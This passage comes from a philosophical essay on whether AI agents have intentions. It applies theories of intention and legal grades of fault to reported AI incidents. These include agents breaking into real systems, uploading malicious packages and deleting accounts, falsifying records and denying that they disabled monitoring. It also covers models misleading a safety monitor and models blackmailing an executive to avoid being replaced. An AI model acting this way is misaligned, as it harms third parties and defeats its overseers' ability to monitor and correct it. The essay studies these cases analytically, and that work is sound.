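John Searle would have denied that any of this amounts to real intention. He distinguished intrinsic from derived intentionality. A shopping list is about butter only because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about butter needs no reader, so its intentionality is intrinsic. Searle also noted that we sometimes speak figuratively, as when we say that a lawn is thirsty, although nothing in the lawn is about water. He held that a computer's states, like the list and the lawn, have no intrinsic intentionality. On his view, an agent's note about Hugging Face refers to the company only because people can read it that way, and the aims we attribute to the agent are not its own.

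Dennett replied with a story in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). You want to live to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have your body put into hibernation and build a robot to look after it. You cannot foresee what the robot will face, so you design it to make its own plans, find energy and deal with other robots that may be competing for the same things. All its aims derive from yours. Dennett argued that if this means the robot's aims are not really its own, the same is true of people's aims, since people are, as Richard Dawkins had described them, survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. He concluded that nobody has intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense.

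Searle answered that natural selection has no purposes, so people cannot have derived theirs from it. He also tied real intentionality to consciousness, holding that only a being capable of conscious thoughts could have any thoughts.

The distinction clearly separates a shopper from a shopping list, which does nothing unless somebody reads it, but it is less clear where an agent belongs. The agents' notes guided what they did next without a person having to read them. People gave the system its aims, but that does not settle the matter either, since children get many of their aims from their parents. Searle's side of the dispute therefore depends mainly on consciousness. Someone who agrees with him about that will not accept good planning as proof of intention, while someone who disagrees will see little reason to treat an agent's borrowed aims as unreal.

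### A rhyme chosen in advance

A representationalist asks whether a network contains states that function as intentions. The best-known evidence is from 2025, when researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line.

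The researchers changed these features to test whether they affected the model's writing. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only at the line break.

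They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to many models in *What's the Plan?*. Using simpler methods, they too could change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by adjusting a model's internal activity.

Williams compared these features with human intentions, and did the same for function vectors, which are internal states that stand for a kind of task. If a prompt contains pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model will answer "up" with "down". Researchers extracted the state that seemed to be responsible and inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common". The model answered "rare". Williams judged both kinds of state by five marks of intention, drawn largely from Bratman:

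| Mark | What it requires | What Williams found |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The state brings about what it represents. | Both kinds of state do this, though training may not have selected them for it. |
| Distance in time | It can concern something later. | It can, though only over a short stretch of text. |
| Abstraction | It can leave details open. | "Give the opposite" covers many different words. |
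| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration. | This is the weakest match. |
| Planning | It shapes the choice of means and limits other plans. | The rhymes provide fairly strong evidence. |

An intention involves commitment. Someone who intends to holiday in Denmark does not also intend to spend the same week in Thailand, even if she would like to. In the model, however, "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and both influence the line. Williams says in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview that such states bias the outcome without committing the model to it. If the model wrote the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with another rhyme the other three.

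Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that people also keep alternatives in mind. Because there could be a strike, Ruth may buy a refundable train ticket and choose a hotel near the coach station. Her backup plan affects how she carries out her main one, but she still intends to take the train. The comparison helps but does not fully answer Williams, because Ruth will take the coach only if something goes wrong with the train, while the model may end with "habit" merely because of a random draw.

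Commitment may also exist outside the features that Williams examined. An agent that writes "first get the login details" can use that note to guide hundreds of later steps, much as people use diaries and lists.

Williams calls his result mixed and doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer. He and five colleagues are more positive in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*. According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, they distinguish three kinds of intention that making art might require and argue that all three may arise in at least some models.

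### A model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a longer task than writing a couplet and looked at both behaviour and internal states. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time.

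The model took more wrong steps in larger and more crowded mazes. But when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance did not change significantly. This suggests it was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal every time.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong steps were towards the key. In another maze, where the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles Ruth's left turn, in which a habit interfered with a plan. The model still reached the goal in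 nearly 99 per cent of runs in the maze without a door, so the result does not show that it lacked that goal.

They also used probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The resulting map classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. Many of the errors may therefore have come from a poor picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Researchers should check how a model represents its situation before concluding from its errors that it lacks a goal.

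Another probe tried to read off the model's coming moves. After the model had reasoned about a maze, the probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time. Before the reasoning, it could do so only 42 per cent of the time, but was better at longer sequences. It got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. With four possible moves at each step, guessing would succeed in

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

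or about 0.1 per cent of cases. The model therefore had some information about its route several steps ahead, though not a detailed plan.

The evidence is weakest on whether these internal states cause the model's behaviour. In the rhyme experiments, changing the planned word changed the line. But when Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal record of its own location or the goal's, simple changes did not reliably alter its moves. The researchers succeeded only when they changed every layer of the network at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The probes might therefore be detecting information that the model does not use in the way the probe results suggest. A representationalist needs states that steer behaviour, and this study has not yet identified them.

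### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside a model can't settle such questions by itself. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. During the trial, she would say much the same things either way. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she says to her husband at home, or whether she would lend the client money. Likewise, a probe that finds a state guiding a model's answers in one task can't show whether that state is a belief or an assumption the model makes only in that task.

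Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and use them to find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only a small part of the body. When they tried these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models similarly, by varying the instructions, the wording of prompts, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can see. They think researchers can answer many practical questions this way without deciding whether models have minds.

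The objection is reasonable against studies of a single couplet, but weaker against the maze study, which varied the task and compared the model's moves with its internal map. Behaviour can also mislead. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that one with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals.

Most of the evidence discussed so far about the agents at Hugging Face is behavioural, including their notes. The agents pursued the break-in over many steps, found means that nobody had suggested and coordinated with one another. An interpretationist has good reason to say that they intended the break-in. A representationalist would also want to find the internal state that represented the company's servers and to know whether changing it would have led the agents to a different target.

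## Intending harm, foreseeing it and being indifferent to it

Even if the agents at Hugging Face intended to break in, they may not have intended to harm anyone. A surgeon intends to cut her patient but hopes to help him. A driver who is late for work may hit a cyclist when she only intended to arrive on time. How much we blame people for a harm depends on how the harm related to what they were trying to do, and criminal law has names for the main possibilities.

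### From malice to carelessness

Suppose Bob starts a fire that destroys Alice's car.

| Attitude to the harm | Bob's case | Grade of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as an end (malice) | He hates Alice and wants to see her car burn. | Purpose |
| Harm as a means | He wants her to miss a job interview so that he gets the job. | Purpose |
| Harm as a foreseen side effect | He burns his own garage for the insurance money, knowing that her car is inside. | Knowledge |
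| Disregard of a known risk | He knows that she often parks there, but he doesn't look. | Recklessness |
| Failure to notice a risk | She has parked there for months, but it never occurs to him that her car might be inside. | Negligence |

The grades come from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. Under it, people cause a harm purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls far below the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

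Purpose is broader than malice, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether an AI wants to hurt us. A kidnapper who has nothing against a child acts as purposely as one who hates her parents. Purpose also doesn't require the person to think success is likely. A sniper who fires at a man a mile away intends to kill him even if he expects to miss. Knowledge and recklessness, by contrast, depend on how likely the person thought the harm was.

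Negligence is different because it requires no thought about the harm. But something must be able to take care to be negligent, which rules out a falling roof tile. We blame Bob because he could have thought of the car and looked.

### A test for what an agent intended

Suppose Bob burns his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also burn Alice's car. We can separate what he intended from what he merely foresaw by asking, for each result, whether he would still have lit the fire if that result were going to happen anyway. He would not have lit it if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if Alice's car were going to burn regardless, so he did not intend to burn the car.

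Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this example to explain a formal test of intention. They built on an earlier definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. In its simplest form, an agent that did a intended the outcome o if there was some alternative b for which

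V(b, if o happens anyway) ≥ V(a)

V is the value that the agent expects from an act, given its own preferences and beliefs.

A hypothetical agent has to pass a test, and passing is worth 10 to it. It can break into a company's system and take the answers, which gives it a 0.9 chance of passing but requires effort that it counts as a loss of 1. Or it can make an honest attempt, which gives it a 0.4 chance.

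| Situation | Break in | Take the test without breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| The agent will get the answers anyway | 8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The company will suffer its loss anyway | 8 | 4 |

The agent breaks in because 8 is more than 4. If it were going to get the answers anyway, it would not break in, because 9 is more than 8. So it intended to get the answers. If the company were going to suffer its loss anyway, the agent would still break in, so it did not intend the loss.

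This would not clear the agent, because the test identifies only what the agent was aiming at. If the agent knew that the company was practically certain to suffer a loss, it caused the loss knowingly. Ward and colleagues say that their test captures direct intent, as opposed to indirect intent, which also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone aims at. A man who blows up a plane to claim the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be delighted if they all survived.

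The test does count harm as intended when it is a means to the agent's goal. Suppose that an administrator would stop the break-in unless the agent first locked her out of her own system, and that locking her out makes up half of the agent's cost of 1. If the agent didn't lock her out, the break-in would fail, and the agent would have only its honest chance of passing, for a score of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. But if an expiring password were going to lock her out anyway, the agent could skip that step and score 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is more than the 8 it gets by locking her out itself. So the agent intended to lock her out, although it had nothing against her.

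Both definitions need one more step to cover malice. Suppose, leaving the administrator aside, that the agent has a grudge and the company's loss is worth 5 to it. Breaking in scores 13. Not breaking in scores 9 if the agent will get the answers anyway, and also 9 if the company will suffer its loss anyway, so neither result alone explains the break-in. If both were going to happen anyway, not breaking in would score 14. Both definitions therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that together satisfy the condition. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, any side effect could be added to it. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the newsletter that the charity starts sending her.

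### What the answer depends on

The test takes its values from the agent's own beliefs, as an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who the man was. A similar defence could apply to an agent that attacks a real company while convinced that it is in a simulation.

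The answer also depends on how finely one describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it round a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If being hit and dying are separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends the man to be hit but not to die, because the trolley would stop even if he survived. If the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him, there is only one event, and the person intends his death.

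The same difficulty arises with break-ins. In the worked example, the company's loss was separate from the agent getting the answers. But a company may reasonably regard copying its private data as the harm, whether or not it loses any money. On that description, an agent that breaks in to copy the data intends the harm.

What an agent intended also depends on which alternatives we compare its action with. Halpern describes a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her. The agent in the worked example intended to get the answers if its alternative was to take the test without breaking in. If its only alternative had been to skip the test, in which case the answers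 would have been useless, we would get the odd result that it intended to pass but not to get the answers.

### Trying the test on real systems

Nobody can look up how much a language model values passing a test. Ward and colleagues therefore suggest a way to judge intention from behaviour alone. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They illustrate this with agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it apparently was not trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places took the coin and stopped heading for the end.

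Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. In another trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

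A third result is harder to believe. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. Testing language models by changing their prompts generally has this problem, because almost any change in wording can affect a model in several ways.

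Even a clean result would be weaker evidence of intention than it seems. The mathematical version assumes that the agent has preferences and chooses whatever serves them best. Someone who doubts that models have intentions will reject that assumption. The behavioural version makes it easy to attribute intentions to almost anything. A thermostat, for example, passes the behavioural test because it leaves the heating off if the sun has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it becomes more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

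The test also does not show that the agent understood an outcome as harm. A two-year-old may pull a cat's tail to hear the cat yowl, and lose interest if it is already yowling. He intends the noise, but he does not intend to hurt the cat unless he knows that the noise means pain.

### Anthropic's verdict on its models

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests much like ExploitGym. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation.

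In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its view, now identifying two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model is willing to do harmful things to finish its task. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

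Anthropic's definition of recklessness is looser than the Model Penal Code's because it does not require the model to have noticed the risk. The incidents differ in whether the model noticed it.

In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms checking new packages. The model used login details from one of these systems to get into that firm's live database. Before the upload, the model had noted that PyPI's defences against bots seemed "like the REAL internet" and that attacking the real PyPI would not be okay. It then decided it was probably in a simulation.

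This looks like conscious disregard of a risk. Researchers later went back to the point shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. Almost none did when the researchers asked at the point where it published the package.

Anthropic also reran the model from two early points after changing what it had seen. At one of them, the model said that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs, and more realistic evidence raised that to 88 per cent. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs whether the evidence suggested a real system or a fake one. If the model had wanted to harm real people, it should have acted more often when the system seemed real, and if it had cared about sparing them, less often. That it did neither suggests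 that it was largely indifferent.

The indifference had limits. When a line of output made it explicit that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also called Mythos 5's assessment of its situation negligent, because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. It was able to notice signs that they were. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its steps. Accounts that judge people by what they actually believed have difficulty with someone who talks himself out of seeing a danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has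 had several beers and sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, and argue that his blame should not depend on his own estimate of the risk. In the similar case of a doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug, they would use the estimate he would have made if he had read them.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company instead of its fictional target, which had almost the same name. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. Stronger evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it accessed the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent. Most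 of the remaining access was only reading. Anthropic calls the model's conduct reckless. Under the Model Penal Code it looks more like negligence, because the model almost never raised the question of permission unprompted.

An unnamed research model took more care. It spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped when it finally recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, since in reruns from the same point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when the instructions included a way to end the task without penalty, the model always used it soon after losing its original target. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had also tried to give up, doing so eight times, but the command for it didn't work.

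Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its task or had tried to hide what it was doing. That is good evidence against malice, but it does not rule out any grade of fault below purpose. Nor does it rule out that the break-ins themselves were purposeful, since the models were trying to complete their tasks by getting into other people's systems.

### "Benign" persistence

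OpenAI has tended to attribute its agents' misconduct to their persistence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, points out that a model that keeps going for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI had paused staff access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered.

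In October 2026 ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Persistence explains why an agent keeps going, but not how much it is at fault. A burglar who tries ten windows is persistent, and so is a postman who keeps ringing the wrong doorbell. The word "benign" may be fair if it means that the agents bore nobody any ill will, but it would be misleading if it suggested that they did not know what they were doing, which would need separate evidence. Some agents noted that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and deliberately broke in anyway. That is a graver fault than Claude Mythos 5's,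 unless Mythos 5 was insincere about the simulation.

Persistence might still lessen an agent's fault if it made the agent less aware of what it knew. Anthropic found something like this in Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the task made the model stop at once in 90 per cent of reruns if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. A person who forgets a warning after a minute of concentrated work is more like someone careless than someone who knowingly does wrong, and the people who designed the work may then deserve more of the blame.

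### Threats

A mugger with a toy gun intends his victim to be afraid, as a means of getting the wallet. If the victim were already terrified and about to hand over the wallet, the mugger wouldn't need to show the gun.

One could try the same test on a chatbot such as Bing. Seth Lazar could tell it, before it threatens him, that he is already frightened and will do whatever it wants. If it then made no threats, that would be some evidence that it threatens people in order to frighten them. If it threatened him anyway, it was more likely just continuing a hostile exchange. Researchers would have to vary the wording many times, because a mention of fear might set off a trained apology, as the name of the explosive may have set off GPT-4's refusal.

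A chatbot that was not trying to frighten anyone could still be at fault, though less seriously, if it represented its reader as a real person who would probably be afraid. Without that representation, its threat would be more like one that a man shouts in his sleep. His wife may be terrified, but he is not even negligent, because he could not take care while asleep. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy would be like that if Google was right to call it nonsensical.

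The warlord's threat passes the test. If the story already contained the threat, the model would write what happens next instead. So the model may well intend the story to contain a threat, but that intention is harmless because it does not involve frightening anyone outside the story.

### Lies and bullshit

On the traditional definition, people lie if they say something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. A chatbot that invents a court case has said something false, but it has lied only if it believed the case didn't exist and aimed to make someone believe it did. Developers usually call such inventions hallucinations.

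Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, rejected both descriptions in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that shows no concern for the truth. A student who has not read a novel, for example, may fill a page about its themes without knowing or caring whether any of it is correct. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the paper, quotes Frankfurt on what the bullshitter hides: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student wants his teacher to think that he is discussing the book.

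Not all of Frankfurt's own examples involve this pretence, so Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguished a hard version of bullshit from a soft one.

| Kind of falsehood | What the speaker thinks of the statement | What the speaker wants the hearer to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It is true. | The statement |
| Lie | It is false. | The statement |
| Hard bullshit | Its truth does not matter. | That the speaker is trying to say what is true |
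| Soft bullshit | Its truth does not matter. | Nothing about the speaker's aims |

Bullshit can also be true by accident, and they count it as bullshit even then.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which requires indifference to the truth but no intention to mislead. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have must fit what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth. It differs from a rock, which is also indifferent, because it produces sentences that look like statements of fact.

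"ChatGPT is bullshit" makes a more tentative case for hard bullshit. Training selected ChatGPT for its ability to imitate human speech, somewhat as breeding selects animals for a trait. If having that function amounts to having an intention, the paper argues, then ChatGPT intends to pass itself off as a person with something to say. The paper acknowledges that this relies on contested views about the mind. The argument also fits poorly with assistants that readily tell users they are AI systems.

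Their argument for soft bullshit has the same weakness as the parrot argument, because it infers what a system does from the task on which its developers first trained it. Post-training also rewards accurate answers, and if selection can give a model the function of sounding human, it can also give it the function of being right. "Bullshit" was a good description when ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of an essay it had not opened, but it is a poor one for an agent that runs its code, sees a test fail and reports it.

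One can partly test whether a speaker is indifferent to the truth by changing the evidence and seeing whether the speaker says something else. In reruns where the evidence pointed to a real target, Claude Mythos 5 became far more likely to say that its target might be real, but no less likely to continue the attack. At least in those reruns, it was not indifferent to the truth about its surroundings, but it mostly failed to act on that truth.

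### Saying one thing and representing another

A model that lied would have to represent a statement as false while making it. Anthropic found some signs of this in Mythos 5.

Some evidence came from questioning the model. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7 per cent of the time. In one case it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, but when challenged it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Anthropic concluded that when two answers contradicted each other, at least one could not be an honest report of what the model believed.

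Other signs came from an Anthropic tool that translates the network's internal activity into a written description. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page and entered a test card number, while the tool described a real page that had just loaded.

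This evidence is suggestive but weak. The tool can make things up, and Anthropic did not find that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A network may also contain signs that something is real without the model having drawn that conclusion, as a man may have all the clues to his wife's affair and still believe that she is faithful. That would be self-deception, which is different from lying. Much of what the model wrote about the simulation was in working notes that were not addressed to anyone, so its answers to the researchers are better candidates for lies.

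Clearer evidence of deceptive conduct comes from the agents at Hugging Face, some of which falsified their own records while looking for ways to fool the scorer. This makes sense only if they could tell the false record from the true one. They aimed to deceive, although their target was a program and the definition of a lie requires a person.

Mythos 5's statements about the simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another model to read what an agent has written and done and flag dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic gave it the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the events as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them. The reasoning had this effect whether it was a lie, bullshit or a sincere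 mistake.

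## What experiments on harmful behaviour show

The attack on Hugging Face happened once, under conditions nobody had planned. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether a model still does harm. This helps them distinguish two explanations, although both can be true of the same act. The model's behaviour should depend on the stories and characters in its training text if it is copying, and on what would help achieve its goal if it is pursuing one.

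### Blackmail in a simulated office

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had language models manage the email of an invented company. They gave each model a goal, such as making American industry more competitive. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many of the models wrote to the executive and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement, although nobody had told them to blackmail anyone.

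Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers concluded that models from every developer sometimes turned to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals.

In this version, the models could have been motivated by their replacement or by the company abandoning the goal it had given them, so Lynch and colleagues varied both. When they said that the new model would have the same goal, leaving replacement as the only motive, models still blackmailed the executive, though at varying rates. When they removed both the replacement and the goal conflict, blackmail almost disappeared.

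So the models don't blackmail people just because they come across their secrets. The controls also resemble the formal test of intention, since a threat would serve no purpose for a model that was in no danger. But removing the danger changes the story as well as the motive. In a thriller, a prisoner who finds a compromising letter about the governor shortly before his execution will use it. If he isn't going to be executed, the letter may be only gossip. A model that was only completing a familiar kind of story could therefore behave in the same way.

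In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This seems to be evidence against copying, because a model that was just acting out a story would have no reason to stop once it recognised that it was in one.

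However, the researchers did not control which runs the model would call real. A model that was already writing a thriller might have called a run real because characters in thrillers believe they are in danger. It might also have behaved better in tests because it had learned what testers like to see. A better method is to change the evidence about whether a run is real. Anthropic later did this with Claude Mythos 5, and it made little difference to how often the model acted outside its test environment.

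### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to talk. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to say something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he also recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. He may have learned only that signing a lot got him the treat sooner.

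Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar faults in research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals that people do not want them to have. They say that researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in words that assume the systems have intentions. They do not rule out scheming, and they want better methods because the risk could be serious.

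The complaint about anecdotes largely doesn't apply to the blackmail study, which measured how often each of 16 models did the same thing. The complaint about controls still applies in part. Summerfield and colleagues point out that many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, and that the result sounds sinister only because of the surrounding story. They suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model also wavers between desserts, its wavering over an order to shut down may not show a wish to survive. Lynch and colleagues removed the conflict, but the controls described above do not put the same conflict into a harmless story.

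Controls also cannot make the scenario less contrived. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers themselves say the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A rate of 96 per cent in such a scenario is therefore no guide to how often models would blackmail people in real offices.

The complaint about language is the hardest to answer. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can improvise as a gangster or an autocrat. We can't infer what the actor wants, or how he behaves at home, from his character's willingness to maim a rival. Better controls would not settle whether a model is only playing a role, because a good improviser also stops making threats when the scene gives his character no reason to make them.

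Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in more detail in *Position*, listing four things that could produce the same suspicious behaviour: following unclear instructions, playing a role, a habit of finishing tasks because training rewarded it, and a real internal goal. In one study, models appeared to sabotage attempts to shut them down. Other researchers later traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

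Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between evidence of what a model does, evidence of what effects this has, and evidence of why it happens. Lynch and colleagues provide good evidence of what the models did. Their controls provide some evidence of why, since they identify which parts of the prompt mattered, but they do not identify anything inside the models that represented survival or the goal.

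### Why later models stopped

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for such problems during training. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic wrote new training data in which fictional AI characters are cornered in similar ways, refuse to do harm and explain why.

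If stories about well-behaved AI systems can stop the blackmail, stories about badly behaved ones may have helped to cause it. This is only weak evidence of copying, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. The blackmail rate of zero may also exaggerate the improvement. The new stories resembled the test, and a model that recognises a famous test may behave better in it, as Claude Opus 4 did when it said that it was being tested. In a follow-up, Anthropic describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid a change to code.

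The Next Web also comments that describing the blackmail as role play does little to separate the AI from the role, because the harm is the same either way. That is true for a victim, but it leaves open whether the model intended the harm.

### From insecure code to malice

Betley and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o and other models that already worked as assistants and trained them further on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but they also sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways that conflict with what people want from the system.

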